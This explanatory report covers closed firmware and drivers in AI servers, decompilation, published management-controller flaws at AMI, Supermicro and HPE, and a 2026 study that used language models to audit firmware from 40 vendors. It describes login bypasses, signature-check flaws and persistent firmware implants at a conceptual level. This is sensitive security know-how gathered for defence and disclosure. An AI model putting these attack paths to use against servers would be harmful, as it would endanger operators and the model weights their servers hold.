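# Closed firmware, accelerator drivers and vendor binaries in AI compute stacks

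## Which parts of an AI server arrive without source code

An AI server is a computer with several graphics processors (GPUs) for training or running AI models. Its owner can read the source code, the text that programmers write, for some of its software, such as the Linux operating system. Much of the rest arrives as binaries, which the vendor has already compiled into machine code. Some binaries are drivers, which let the operating system use a device. Others are firmware, which a device stores and runs on its own processor, outside the operating system of the main computer (the host).

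The server also holds model weights, the numbers that a model learned in training. Firmware and drivers can access those weights, so a flaw in either puts the weights at risk, however carefully the owner has checked everything else. AI tools can already search source code for flaws, which raises the questions of whether they can also examine the closed parts and whether licence terms and the law allow the customer to use them for this.

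### One server, part by part

NVIDIA's DGX H100 is a good example because its firmware list is public. According to NVIDIA, the server contains eight H100 GPUs with 640 GB of memory in total, two Intel Xeon processors and eight ConnectX-7 network cards. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2* lists firmware versions for about two dozen components, including the drives and power supplies. Eight other companies make some of these components. Customers download the firmware as packages from a support portal. For the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard, the release highlights list a fixed memory leak and improved performance and stability. Anyone who wants to know exactly which code changed has to compare the old and new binaries.

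These are the parts that matter most for the weights:

| Component | What it does | What it can reach | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | Powers, reinstalls and watches the host, even when the host is off | The host's disk and boot settings; on some models, host memory | A compiled package |
| Boot firmware | Starts the CPUs and loads the operating system | Host memory, and whatever loads after it | A compiled package |
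| GPU firmware | Starts and manages the GPU, and checks what may run on it | GPU memory, where the weights sit during computation; shared areas of host memory | Compiled files for some processors in the GPU, no file for others |
| Kernel driver | Controls the GPU with the operating system's full privileges | Host memory and the GPU | Source code or a binary, at the customer's choice |
| User-space driver | Runs inside ordinary programs and passes their work to the GPU | All the data of the program it runs in, weights included | Compiled libraries |
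| Network card | Moves data between servers | GPU memory and host memory, without going through the CPU | A compiled image, sometimes encrypted |
| The silicon itself | Executes all of the above | Everything | A finished chip, without its design files |

Security audits often overlook the BMC, according to Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs*, although access to one is "effectively physical access to the host system". NVIDIA's offensive security team tested this on BMC firmware that is common in data centres, working from a firmware image without source code. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, the team took over the BMC, used it to write to the flash chip that holds the host's boot settings, and switched off Secure Boot, which allows only approved software to start. Some BMCs can also access the host's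 main memory directly, as Synacktiv's *Using your BMC as a DMA device* reports from work on HPE servers. Whether another vendor's BMC can do the same depends on how the board is wired.

The weights are exposed on the GPU because code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory before the GPU can work on them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) explains this in a study of the H100's confidential computing mode, which is meant to keep data secret even from the server's operator. Even in that mode, the GPU System Processor (GSP), which runs most of the GPU's management code, can copy data out of GPU memory, though it encrypts the copy first. NVIDIA's GPUDirect technology also lets network cards read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. According to NVIDIA's *Core Components*, the newer DGX B200 also carries BlueField-3 data processing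 units, which are network cards with their own processors and operating systems, and therefore more firmware to check.

The kernel driver is the only row in the table with source code. NVIDIA publishes the source of its open kernel modules with every driver release. H100 owners can use the open or the closed version, while GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later work only with the open one. The user-space half of the driver comes only as compiled files, which are the same with either version. According to NVIDIA's driver documentation, they include the CUDA library, through which AI programs use the GPU, and a compiler that turns an intermediate code called PTX into GPU machine code. A closed program can therefore produce the instructions that the GPU runs on the weights.

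The open kernel driver is also much smaller, with a core of 6.3 MB against 44 MB for the closed version, according to the website threedots.ovh. Part of that gap is firmware embedded in the closed binary, so the difference is not an exact measure of missing code. But the GSP now does initialisation and management work that the driver once did on the CPU, as NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware* explains. The GSP's code comes as a binary, so somebody who audits every line of the open driver's source still has not seen the source of the code that the GSP runs. Gu and colleagues even found a compiled file, the GSP's first-stage code, inside the published source.

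### From source code to binary and back

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a particular processor and keeps little that the processor does not need. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) describes the loss of comments, variable and function names, and much of the information about data types. Loops and conditions become jumps between addresses, and a data structure survives only as a set of distances from a starting address. Optimisation further obscures the original structure, for instance by copying the body of one function into another. Many different source texts can also produce the same binary, which *SoK* (2026), a review of AI-based source recovery, treats as the root of the difficulty. No method can therefore recover the original source with certainty.

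A ten-line function in C, a common language for firmware, makes the loss easier to see. It counts overheated sensors:

```c
struct sensor { int id; int limit; int reading; };
/* Count the sensors at or above their limit. */
int count_hot(const struct sensor *s, int n)
{
    int hot = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        if (s[i].reading > s[i].limit)
            hot++;
    return hot;
}
```

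A compiler for Intel processors can reduce this to 25 bytes. In a stripped binary, one from which the vendor has removed the names, those bytes are all that remains. A disassembler can at least print them as instructions, with the address on the left and the bytes in the middle:

```
00101140  31 c0         xor   eax, eax
00101142  85 f6         test  esi, esi
00101144  7e 12         jle   00101158
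00101146  8b 57 04      mov   edx, [rdi+4]
00101149  39 57 08      cmp   [rdi+8], edx
0010114c  7e 02         jle   00101150
0010114e  ff c0         inc   eax
00101150  48 83 c7 0c   add   rdi, 12
00101154  ff ce         dec   esi
00101156  75 ee         jne   00101146
00101158  c3            ret
```

A decompiler goes a step further and reconstructs approximate source code. Ghidra, a widely used one that has been open source since 2019, would produce something close to this:

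```c
int FUN_00101140(long param_1, int param_2)
{
  int iVar1;

  iVar1 = 0;
  if (0 < param_2) {
    do {
      if (*(int *)(param_1 + 4) < *(int *)(param_1 + 8)) {
        iVar1 = iVar1 + 1;
      }
      param_1 = param_1 + 0xc;
      param_2 = param_2 + -1;
    } while (param_2 != 0);
  }
  return iVar1;
}
```

The function's behaviour is still visible in the loop, the comparison and the counter. A label made from the function's address has replaced the name `count_hot`. The structure is gone, so `limit` and `reading` appear only as values 4 and 8 bytes past an address. The only trace of `id` is that the loop advances 12 bytes (`0xc`) at a time, which leaves room for one more number.

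The function should also count readings at or above the limit, according to its comment, but the code counts only those above it. Anyone who reads the source can notice this mistake, but the decompiled version lacks the comment, which was the only record of the intended behavior. Both versions show that the function never checks `n` against the real size of the array, so the loop reads past the end if `n` is too large. Decompiled code seems better suited to finding memory errors like this than errors where the program handles memory correctly but does the wrong thing.

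Real firmware decompiles less cleanly than this. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) describes output with placeholder types such as `undefined4`, raw offsets and many `goto` jumps. In *REBENCH*, Won, Ma and Jin (2026) show Ghidra splitting a structure of three variables into three separate variables once the names are gone. Source-code auditors, whether conventional scanners or AI models, are designed for a repository they can search and often build, which a stripped binary doesn't provide. They can read decompiler output, but it may not compile, and the types and names that many of their checks depend on are missing or made up.

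AI can restore some of this. In the survey by Shimane and colleagues, 117 of 394 primary studies use machine learning, mostly to recover names, tidy a decompiler's output or translate a binary directly into source. Conventional methods still dominate control-flow recovery. The AI results can look better than they are. *SK2Decompile* (2025) reports that LLM4Decompile, a language model for decompilation, correctly turned tangled jumps into a readable loop but gave the program's `Table` and `Entry` types the same wrong generic name. An ordinary decompiler marks gaps with placeholders such as `undefined4`, but a model that rewrites the code may fill them with plausible inventions, so the reader can no longer tell where they were.

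It is also unclear how well these results carry over to vendor firmware. Of the 116 machine-learning studies that Shimane and colleagues examined closely, 89 score the output by matching it against a reference, and far fewer run the recovered code to see if it behaves correctly. Because a reference requires the source code, Won and colleagues excluded firmware without it from their benchmark, so their scores come from open-source programs.

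Decompilation lets an analyst read a program without running it, while emulation runs a device's firmware on another computer that imitates the device. If a suspected flaw crashes the emulated program, the evidence for it is much stronger. Imitating the device is hard because firmware constantly reads and writes hardware registers, small storage cells that control the device, and the emulator has to respond as the real chip would. Many BMCs are ARM computers running Linux, for which good emulators exist, though emulating the board-specific parts still takes work. Emulating a GPU is much harder because NVIDIA does not publish what most of the H100's control registers do.

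### Four barriers

Both techniques require a file to analyze, and sometimes the analyst has none. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP), which checks the firmware that may start on an H100, boots from read-only memory inside the GPU, according to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, a page of Linux driver documentation. The customer never receives that boot code as a download, so someone would have to extract it from the chip before a decompiler could help. Gu and colleagues could not establish how NVIDIA supplies or updates the firmware for SEC2, another security processor in the same GPU. They also could not determine which processor produces the GPU's attestation report, the signed statement about what firmware the GPU is running. NVIDIA's patents assign that job to SEC2, but a presentation assigns it to the FSP.

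A vendor can also encrypt the file it supplies, so that nobody can read it without a key, which may exist only inside the chip. Signing is a separate measure that controls which firmware a device accepts. The vendor adds a cryptographic mark that only it can make, and the device rejects firmware that lacks a valid one. NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update* describes such a check for network cards from the ConnectX-4 onwards. Signing prevents a customer from installing an altered version, such as one with extra logging for an audit, but anyone may still be able to read the original. Signed firmware can also contain flaws.

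Encrypted firmware takes more work to inspect, as two of HPE's management controllers show. In 2017 two researchers studied the iLO 4, the BMC in many HPE servers. Its firmware was on the vendor's website, "signed, but not encrypted" (Perigaud, 2017, *RCE vulnerability in HP iLO*), so they could start without removing a chip from the board. Within a few hours they had the web server program open in a disassembler, and they later found a critical flaw in it. Firmware for the successor, the iLO 5, began to arrive as an encrypted block at the start of 2020. Gazet, Perigaud and Czarny (2021), in *HPE iLO 5 security*, then had to analyse the encryption scheme and the chip's cryptographic hardware before they could assess the firmware. They aimed to produce a tool that would let anyone decrypt the updates, so encryption need not prevent inspection permanently.

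The DGX H100 uses ConnectX-7 network cards, a generation that supports this kind of encryption. NVIDIA lists flash encryption among the ConnectX-7's features, and its manual page *Verifying the Firmware Image* has separate rules for encrypted images from that model onwards. Not every image is necessarily encrypted. When one is, and the customer has only the file, NVIDIA's tool verifies only the checksums of a single section. These can reveal a damaged file, but not what the firmware does.

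A file that anyone can open may still be very hard to understand. When NVIDIA first shipped the GSP firmware, threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) used a standard command to identify it as a 34 MB program for RISC-V processors, with the names stripped out. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that the GSP files Linux developers later added to their shared firmware collection, for three generations of consumer GPUs, came to 62 MB. Analysts don't need a secret key to read these files, but they lack time and don't know what the thousands of unnamed functions are for. AI can probably help most with this problem, since a model can read and label functions far faster than a person, who can then check the ones that look dangerous.

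A chip can have a design fault, or misbehave physically under certain conditions, even when every program that runs on it is correct. An analyst could read the complete source code of the server's firmware and drivers and find nothing wrong. Finding such a fault requires measuring the hardware or examining its design files, which the customer does not have.

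## Management controller flaws found by hand: AMI MegaRAC and Supermicro, 2013 to 2025

The first well-known BMC flaws were in a public specification, so finding them did not require a disassembler. Intel, Dell, HP and other large companies developed IPMI, the older protocol for giving a BMC commands over a network, and version 2.0 came out in 2004. In January 2013 the security researcher Dan Farmer published a critique of the protocol and the controllers that use it. Farmer (2013), in *IPMI*, compared BMCs to black boxes that their owners cannot log in to, patch or scan for malware. Farmer had first used IPMI only a couple of months earlier and found the flaws with three servers, some network scans and a lot of reading, which suggests that hardly anyone had looked for them before.

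### Why IPMI passwords have to be recoverable

A website normally stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that lets the site check a login but not work out the password. The user sends the password, and the site scrambles it the same way and compares the results. IPMI 2.0 avoids sending the password at all. Instead, the client and the BMC each combine it with data from the current session and send the result as proof:

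`proof = HMAC(password, session data)`

HMAC is a standard function whose output only someone with the password can compute. Moore explains in *Lights Out* that the BMC needs the password itself for this calculation, so it can't store only a one-way hash. Every BMC that follows the specification therefore has to store its passwords in a recoverable form.

In 2013 Rapid7 found passwords stored in clear text on Supermicro baseboard management controllers (BMCs). A maker can encrypt the passwords, but the BMC has to decrypt them on its own, so the key must be somewhere on the same board. HD Moore, who wrote testing tools for the 2013 defects, found that Lenovo protects each board's passwords with a separate key in a secure chip, while Supermicro compiled a single key into its firmware. Anyone who can take apart the public firmware file can therefore decrypt a password database exported from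 any controller running that firmware.

Another weakness in the login exchange is that the BMC sends its proof before the client has shown that it knows the password. Anyone with a valid username can collect that proof and test guesses against it on another computer, where the BMC cannot count failed attempts or lock the account. Farmer also found a setting, "cipher 0", that accepts any password, and many BMCs that shipped with anonymous access switched on. Operators can turn off both, but the early proof is part of the specification. In 2026, Moore still received it from 59.4% of the 40,634 internet-facing hosts that answered IPMI.

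The US government alert *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)*, issued in July 2013 and now archived by CISA, advised operators to confine IPMI to a restricted management network. It warned that one IPMI password gives access to every computer in a managed group and that few tools, if any, can detect a compromised BMC. The newer protocol, Redfish, has not removed the problem. In a 2021 entry in *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI*, Farmer complained that servers now ran both protocols, which gave attackers more code to attack.

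### NVIDIA's study of AMI's firmware

Mistakes in a maker's implementation of a public specification are visible only in the maker's code. The CERT Coordination Center's *Supermicro IPMI based on ATEN firmware contain multiple vulnerabilities* (2013) describes an early example, a buffer overflow in the login screen of Supermicro's BMC. The screen did not properly limit the length of the username and password, so an overlong entry could overwrite nearby memory and might let an attacker run code on the controller.

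Ten years later NVIDIA found the same kind of mistake in firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), whose MegaRAC software runs the BMCs of many server makers, including NVIDIA. Alex Tereshkin and Adam Zabrocki, of NVIDIA's offensive security team, presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in August 2023. The team came across the bugs while analysing NVIDIA's own hardware, according to InfoconDB's *Breaking BMC* (2023), but it had no access to AMI's source code. It later found leftover update files on the host's unencrypted disk, which gave it the original BMC firmware to study alongside the device image.

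The team found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. The login code compared usernames with a standard function that stops at the first wrong character, so the response time revealed how much of a guess was right. The firmware encrypted its user database but kept the keys beside it. An undocumented function let any logged-in user read and change the memory of the BMC's IPMI program. The worst flaw NVIDIA describes required no login. A logging routine copied unchecked input into a fixed-size buffer during the login attempt, and the team used this to take control of the program.

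That exploit was easy to write because the firmware lacked protections that have been standard elsewhere for years. Modern systems load programs at unpredictable addresses, block code from running in memory meant for data, and place guard values next to buffers so that an overflow stops the program. These protections make many bugs much harder to exploit, though they don't remove them. An analyst can usually tell from a binary whether the protections are present, and a customer who cannot read the code could still ask for them in a purchase contract.

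All 18 flaws were in one firmware package, so the count doesn't indicate how many flaws other makers' code contains. It does show how many a skilled team can find without source code, although few operators have such a team. NVIDIA sent AMI detailed reports and issued its own CVE numbers while AMI prepared fixes, so that NVIDIA's customers could act sooner.

### CVE-2024-54085

In 2023, the firmware security company Eclypsium reported a way to bypass MegaRAC's login, and AMI patched it. Eclypsium then found another bypass, CVE-2024-54085, in MegaRAC's Redfish interface. According to Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain*, it was unclear whether AMI's earlier fix was incomplete or a change elsewhere had caused the new flaw.

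Redfish has an internal channel between the BMC and the server's host, on which the BMC can be set to accept requests without a password. MegaRAC recognised these requests by an address in the request itself, which the sender can set. An attacker elsewhere on the network could therefore pose as the host and create an administrator account. The attacker could then install malware, tamper with firmware, damage components by raising the voltage, or force the server into endless reboots.

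This is not a memory error, so it could easily have escaped notice in decompiled code. But it was easier for Eclypsium to spot because this part of MegaRAC is written in Lua, a scripting language, and the decompiled file still had descriptive function names.

Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on physical and emulated HPE Cray XD670 servers, on an Asus server only in emulation, and on an ASRock Rack device only by reading the code. SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover* adds Lenovo to the affected makers. It also lists Dell, Gigabyte, Huawei and NVIDIA among the companies whose devices use AMI's BMC firmware, though not all of those devices necessarily had the flaw.

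The flaw scores 10.0, the maximum on the standard severity scale, when the Redfish interface is open to the internet. Eclypsium found roughly 1,000 exposed controllers that might be vulnerable, a tiny share of the millions of devices that run AMI's firmware. On an internal network, the score is 9.4 or 9.6, depending on the version of the scale. An attacker there needs access to the management network but no password.

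The Hacker News reported that AMI released its patch on 11 March 2025. Eclypsium published its findings later that month and knew of no attacks at the time. On 25 June CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to act. The entry in the vulnerability database of NIST, the US standards institute, repeats CISA's instruction to apply the vendor's mitigations or, if there are none, stop using the product.

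### How a firmware fix reaches the operator

Server operators could not use AMI's patch right away, because AMI gives its fixes to server makers, and each maker has to merge them into its own version of the firmware, test the result and publish an update. HPE and Lenovo had done this by the time of Eclypsium's announcement. A reseller can add another step. Thomas-Krenn's *Security Advisories for Supermicro BMC*, for example, directs the company's customers to updates for the Supermicro boards in its products. Operators then have to schedule downtime and install the update on every server.

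A customer who knows exactly what is wrong still can't skip these steps. Without the source, they can't correct the code and recompile it. They could edit the binary directly, but most large makers' BMCs reject firmware that the maker has not signed, as Farmer noted when Facebook released OpenBMC, an open-source alternative.

It can be hard even to find out whether a server is affected. NIST lists the vulnerable versions by AMI's numbers, 12 up to but not including 12.7 and 13 up to but not including 13.5, but HPE used its own numbers, 1.09, 1.13 and 1.17, for the firmware that Eclypsium tested. A customer cannot match the two sets of numbers without HPE's advisory, and a maker that has not yet investigated cannot offer one. The same NIST entry lists nine NetApp appliances, whose owners may never have heard of AMI.

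Because the firmware is not encrypted, both analysts and attackers could look for the faulty check directly. Eclypsium warned that an exploit is not difficult to write once somebody has found the flaw in a decompiled image. Until the update arrives, the operator's main defence is to keep the BMC off any network that an attacker can reach.

### Supermicro's three rounds of fixes

An update can also fail to fix the flaw. Supermicro's BMCs check the signature on new firmware before installing it, but Binarly, another firmware security company, spent much of 2025 showing that the check did not work. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) traces the failure to a table in the uploaded file that lists the regions the signature covers. The BMC computes a hash over those regions and uses a public key to compare it with the signature. Whoever supplies the file also supplies the table, and so chooses what the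 BMC checks. The signature would still match if an attacker kept the genuine signed content in an unused part of the file, pointed the table at it, and put altered code where the BMC would run it.

Tereshkin found the original flaw, CVE-2024-10237, and Supermicro credited the discovery in the bulletin that accompanied its first fix. The bulletin also covers two buffer overflows in the code that reads the uploaded file. Binarly then examined the patched firmware:

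| Fixes announced | Flaws | Found by | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | NVIDIA | Binarly bypassed the fix |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198 | Binarly | Binarly bypassed both fixes |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 and CVE-2025-12007 | Binarly | Binarly judged the flaws fixed |

The January 2025 fix limited where signed regions could be and which regions could count as signed. The BMC still searched the file for a table and used the first one it found, even if it was not Supermicro's. The next fix for the same boards addressed this but removed the checks that the first had added, as Ivanov (2026) discovered in *Have you patched?*. The final version ensures that the signature covers the table the BMC reads. An operator who had installed the first update and read the bulletin would reasonably have thought the flaw was fixed. Binarly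 found that the problem remained by analysing the new binaries and testing altered images on real boards.

CVE-2025-6198 affected boards with a root of trust, a hardware-backed check that is supposed to ensure that a controller starts only approved firmware. Ivanov ran a modified operating system kernel on one such board and concluded that the hardware verified only the bootloader, the small program that starts first. Binarly had previously found that some Supermicro devices relied on a test key, and Supermicro's security team had replied that the root of trust made this harmless. Customers without access to the code could not have checked that claim, which Ivanov's finding undermined. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, told The Hacker News (2025) that it was "not accurate".

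These flaws are less severe than AMI's in that the attacker must already have administrator access to the BMC. Supermicro scored both September flaws at 7.2 and knew of no attacks that used them. They are dangerous because an intruder can install altered firmware that stays on the controller. The bulletin lists nearly 100 affected boards and modules for CVE-2025-6198 and 33 for CVE-2025-7937. Matrosov said that the affected fleets include servers in AI data centres, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*.

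Ivanov had two reservations about the final fix. First, Supermicro kept the same signing keys, although other checks now block a return to the older, vulnerable versions. Second, on the board with the root of trust, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, whereas the old ones ran in a protected environment. An attacker with full control of the BMC might therefore be able to disable the new checks, and Ivanov could not see why Supermicro had put them there.

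### iLOBleed

Attackers had already used altered BMC firmware. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, an implant it had found in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controllers. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers*, the attackers had used it since 2020 against organisations in Iran. It erased the server's disks at intervals, in case an administrator restored the system.

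Reinstalling the operating system did not help, because that writes only to the host's disks, and the BMC keeps its firmware, settings and accounts on a separate flash chip. Replacing the disks would not help for the same reason. The BMC also keeps running when the host is shut down.

The implant could interfere with attempts to install clean BMC firmware because the controller carries out the update itself. It blocked the update, displayed a fake progress screen and reported the new version number. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* describes the mistake that revealed it. An infected controller reported version 2.55 but still showed the login page of version 2.30, which HPE had redesigned between the two versions. A tool that only collected version numbers would have missed the infection.

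How the attackers got in is less certain. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's forum, a customer reported being told by HPE's support staff that iLOBleed exploited a flaw patched in 2017. This was CVE-2017-12542, the critical flaw in the iLO 4's web server. Perigaud, Gazet and Czarny (2018), who found it, also demonstrated that an intruder could plant a backdoor in the firmware. If the support staff were right, prompt updates would have protected the victims.

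An Amnpardaz employee disagreed in the same thread and reported attacks on fully patched servers. HPE's controllers accepted older firmware, so an attacker with sufficient access could install a vulnerable version, infect it, and make the controller appear up to date. The iLO 5 can refuse such downgrades, but the option was off by default. HPE may have been right about how the flaw arose but wrong about which servers were safe.

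The employee also wrote that customers had no trusted way to verify a server's firmware, and Amnpardaz released a scanner later that month. Before anyone can build such a tool, somebody has to work out how the controller stores and runs its code. *Riding the lightning* (Perigaud, Gazet and Czarny, 2019) puts the effort to understand HPE's iLO at more than 200 days.

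## AI-assisted analysis of BMC firmware from 40 vendors: the Lights Out study of 2026

Few people can read BMC firmware, and those who can have usually studied one vendor at a time. In July 2026, Moore used language models to analyze firmware from 40 vendors. The main phase took about a month, and Moore presented the results in August at the Black Hat and DEF CON security conferences under the title *Lights Out*. Moore runs runZero, a company that identifies devices on networks and has since become part of Dragos, another security company.

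The study covers any device that lets an administrator reach equipment when its normal network connection is down, so not all 40 vendors make BMCs. It also includes power equipment from Eaton and APC and serial console devices from Lantronix.

Moore first collected the firmware, installed unpacking tools, Ghidra and the emulator QEMU, and built a test harness so the work could run unattended. The models then repeated the same loop for weeks. In each pass, they recorded a possible flaw and tried to refute it, and most were refuted. Those that remained were tested in an emulator and, where Moore had the hardware, on a real server. Moore also counted how many devices in use had the same flaw.

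| Stage | What came out of it |
|---|---|
| Unpacking | 282 firmware versions, in 374 files of 61 GB; 168 opened to a full file system |
| Decompilation | 1,897 modules of C code |
| Emulation | 69 unpacked images ran at least some of their own programs; 11 started a real kernel |
| Physical tests | Nine servers of five models, from two vendors |
| Outcome | 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories |

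### Images that did not open

Most BMCs run Linux, and their firmware contains a file system with the controller's programs, libraries and settings. Standard tools fully unpacked 168 of these file systems, from 33 of the 40 vendors, without decryption keys. Moore sorts the images that yielded no Linux file system into three classes.

Some devices, including products from APC, Eaton, Tripp Lite and Moxa, don't run Linux. They use a small real-time operating system or a single program that runs directly on the chip. There is no file system to unpack, but the firmware file contains machine code that a decompiler can analyze.

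HPE's iLO 4, 5 and 6 have no file system either. HPE supplies one large signed program that holds the operating system and every service. Signing doesn't hide the contents, so Moore could analyse the program directly once Ghidra had loaded it correctly.

Huawei's older iBMC firmware was the only class with no offline route to decryption. Huawei encrypts the firmware and puts the key in the same file, but that key is itself encrypted. The private key needed to unlock it is in a secure element, a chip that uses a key without releasing it. An analyst who has only the file therefore cannot decrypt it, even with a better model or more computing time. Any remaining route requires the physical controller.

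Moore could decrypt files when the key was in the firmware. For example, a configuration backup from a Supermicro X10 board was wrapped in four layers of encryption and packaging, but the firmware contained everything needed to open it because the BMC has to open its own backups. The layers also did not verify who had written a backup. Moore found that on about four generations of boards, an altered backup could plant a file that survives a factory reset and that the BMC runs with full privileges every time it starts.

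### Rebuilding HPE's image

The iLO 4 image is a 24 MB program for INTEGRITY, a real-time operating system from Green Hills. A program file normally has a table that maps its bytes to memory addresses. HPE's table has 626 entries. According to one of Moore's slides, 310 of them are marked as having no bytes in the file, but according to another slide, all 626 are.

Ghidra's standard loader followed this table and laid out empty memory. It then listed about 672 nonexistent functions, found no links between the code and its text messages, and produced hundreds of thousands of warnings, so a language model would have had almost nothing real to analyse.

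The file also has a second table, which divides the program into sections and gives their true addresses. Moore imported the file as raw bytes and placed each section at its listed address before running Ghidra's analysis. This time the analysis finished without further repairs, and Ghidra could decompile the program one module at a time.

The size of the image caused more trouble. An earlier attempt had run out of memory at 24 GB, so Moore doubled the limit to 48 GB and restarted the decompiler after every 1,500 functions. Even so, 14 of 24 runs ran out of memory at some point and reported success anyway. The log can be wrong, so anyone who leaves such work to an unattended agent has to check the output directly.

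The addresses in the decompiled code also differed from those the running controller uses, because INTEGRITY gives each task its own memory layout. Moore's first test of a suspected flaw on a real iLO 4 used the decompiler's address and caused no crash, restart or log entry. The same test worked with a corrected address. Without that correction, a real flaw could easily have ended up among the refuted leads.

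Moore received tips on INTEGRITY from Fabien Perigaud and another researcher, known as Sn0rkY, who are both thanked in the acknowledgements. Perigaud's team had earlier spent more than 200 days studying HPE's controllers, so the 2026 study was fast partly because people had already done some of the work by hand.

### From decompiled code to a running device

A decompiled function can look vulnerable even when another part of the program makes it safe. To check for such false positives, Moore built 33 test environments. The simplest were simulators that implemented only IPMI. Others ran a single vendor program, such as the web server, with small substitutes for the missing hardware. The most complete booted a vendor's whole firmware image.

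In emulation, OpenBMC and some of AMI's firmware booted completely. Only individual programs ran from the ATEN software in many Supermicro controllers. Moore got Dell's iDRAC 10 to do about 90% of what the full hardware does, again with substitutes for missing parts. HPE's INTEGRITY firmware did not boot, so the work on it relied on the decompiled code and real controllers.

Six images from four vendors booted as shipped on an emulated board with an ASPEED AST2600, a common BMC chip. Testing them revealed two ways to bypass a login, which supports emulating a whole image where possible. Emulation is also much cheaper than buying a server from every maker.

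The physical tests covered only two vendors, but the confirmed findings come from 31, so many findings must rest on decompiled code, an emulator or harmless queries to devices in use. "Confirmed" therefore doesn't always mean that Moore showed the flaw on a real device. Moore's rule was to label anything unproven as unproven.

### What the models and Moore found

Of the 123 confirmed findings, Moore rated nine critical and 14 high. The other 100 were medium, low or informational. Dell and H3C had the most confirmed findings, with 12 each, followed by Lantronix with 11. Supermicro had nine and HPE eight. These counts are weak evidence of which maker is safest, because Moore had more firmware and better test equipment for some makers than for others.

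Most of the findings require a valid login. An attacker who has one could use them to gain more control, stay on the controller after a restart or move on to the host. Four chains of flaws, in the software of three vendors, give an attacker administrator access without a login. According to Moore, chained flaws often lead to full control of the BMC, but replacing the firmware from there is harder, and taking over the host is harder still.

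Many of the most serious flaws are in the IPMI login. The specification divides the login into steps, and the BMC should confirm that each has succeeded before it accepts the next. Some controllers accepted the last step even if an earlier one had not happened. Others let a client repeat a step on an open session, which could attach the session to a different identity.

Another flaw affects messages sent after login. The client and the BMC agree at the start of a session to sign and encrypt their messages, but in three vendors' code, the BMC checked for a signature only if the message was marked as signed. A sender could omit the mark, and the BMC would run the command with the session owner's privileges. AMI's Redfish bypass and Supermicro's faulty signature check had a similar cause, since in both, the sender could decide what the BMC checked.

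Logic errors like these are usually hard to spot in decompiled code. They are somewhat easier to find in IPMI code because a model can compare it with the public specification, which sets out what a BMC must check at each step. This may be why the method worked so well on the login code. That code had also received little scrutiny, since Moore lists only one published flaw in this layer between 2013 and the new study.

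The study also found memory errors. In the iLO 4's SSH server, which administrators use for text commands, a length check treats a very large number as negative and accepts it. An attacker can then send data over the network that overwrites the program's memory, without logging in. Moore used this flaw on a real controller to recover the factory password, repeated the result after a restart, and logged in with the password.

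Models are also useful for work that is simple but would take a person too long. The study lists 1,498 vendor-specific entries for commands through which a BMC can affect its host, from 19 vendors and 34 generations of controller. Of these, 252 reach the host's chips, memory or firmware directly. According to tables in their firmware, six vendors let ordinary user accounts run commands that change an AMD processor's power and temperature limits, though a device may enforce a stricter rule than its table sets.

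Some findings needed almost no interpretation. Dell's iDRAC 10 contained a fallback encryption key that a developer had marked for removal before release. Public firmware files also contained private keys for encrypted connections. Anyone can extract these keys, and Moore's internet scan found 13,669 hosts that use one.

The results also include login flaws in OpenBMC, findings on NVIDIA's BlueField-3, and work on hardware bridges in ASPEED's chips that give the host access to the BMC's memory.

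### Where the tokens went

The models processed 38 billion tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words, in 206 sessions between 1 July and 2 August. They wrote only 161 million of these. Nearly all the rest was earlier material that the models reread as they worked, about 235 tokens for each one they wrote. Moore divides the total by stage:

| Stage | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
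| Measurement at scale | 18.8 billion | 50% |
| Materials and notes | 5.7 billion | 15% |
| Reproduction and emulation | 5.4 billion | 14% |
| Drafting advisories | 3.9 billion | 10% |
| Exploit development | 2.3 billion | 6% |
| Unpacking and analysis | 1.9 billion | 5% |

Unpacking and analysing the firmware, work that once required a rare specialist, took the fewest tokens. Drafting the advisories took twice as many, and finding out which devices have a flaw took ten times as many.

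The split is approximate because Moore assigned each whole session to one stage. It also leaves out human time and the cost of the test servers. The large share for measurement partly reflects the study's aims, since an operator checking only its own servers does not need to scan the internet. Without measurement, unpacking and analysis would still be only about 10% of the remaining tokens, and most would go to testing, record-keeping and reporting.

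Moore tested each new version of the scanner by replaying responses saved from earlier scans. In one comparison, a check that had matched 11,761 devices matched only 2,614. The responses were the same, so the fault was in the scanner. Moore notes that no ordinary test of the program would have caught it.

### Eight models on one module

Moore compared eight models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, by giving each the same decompiled module, the part of the iLO 4 firmware that handles IPMI. Moore tracked twelve entries, some single flaws and others weaknesses or open questions, and rechecked each line by line against the code.

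| Entry | Models that reported it |
|---|---|
| The BMC does not require a signature on every message | 8 |
| The BMC sends proof of a password before the client has proved anything | 8 |
| Status codes reveal which accounts exist | 8 |
| One logging level records session keys | 8 |
| The time taken to compare signatures depends on their content | 8 |
| The quality of the session's random numbers is unverified | 8 |
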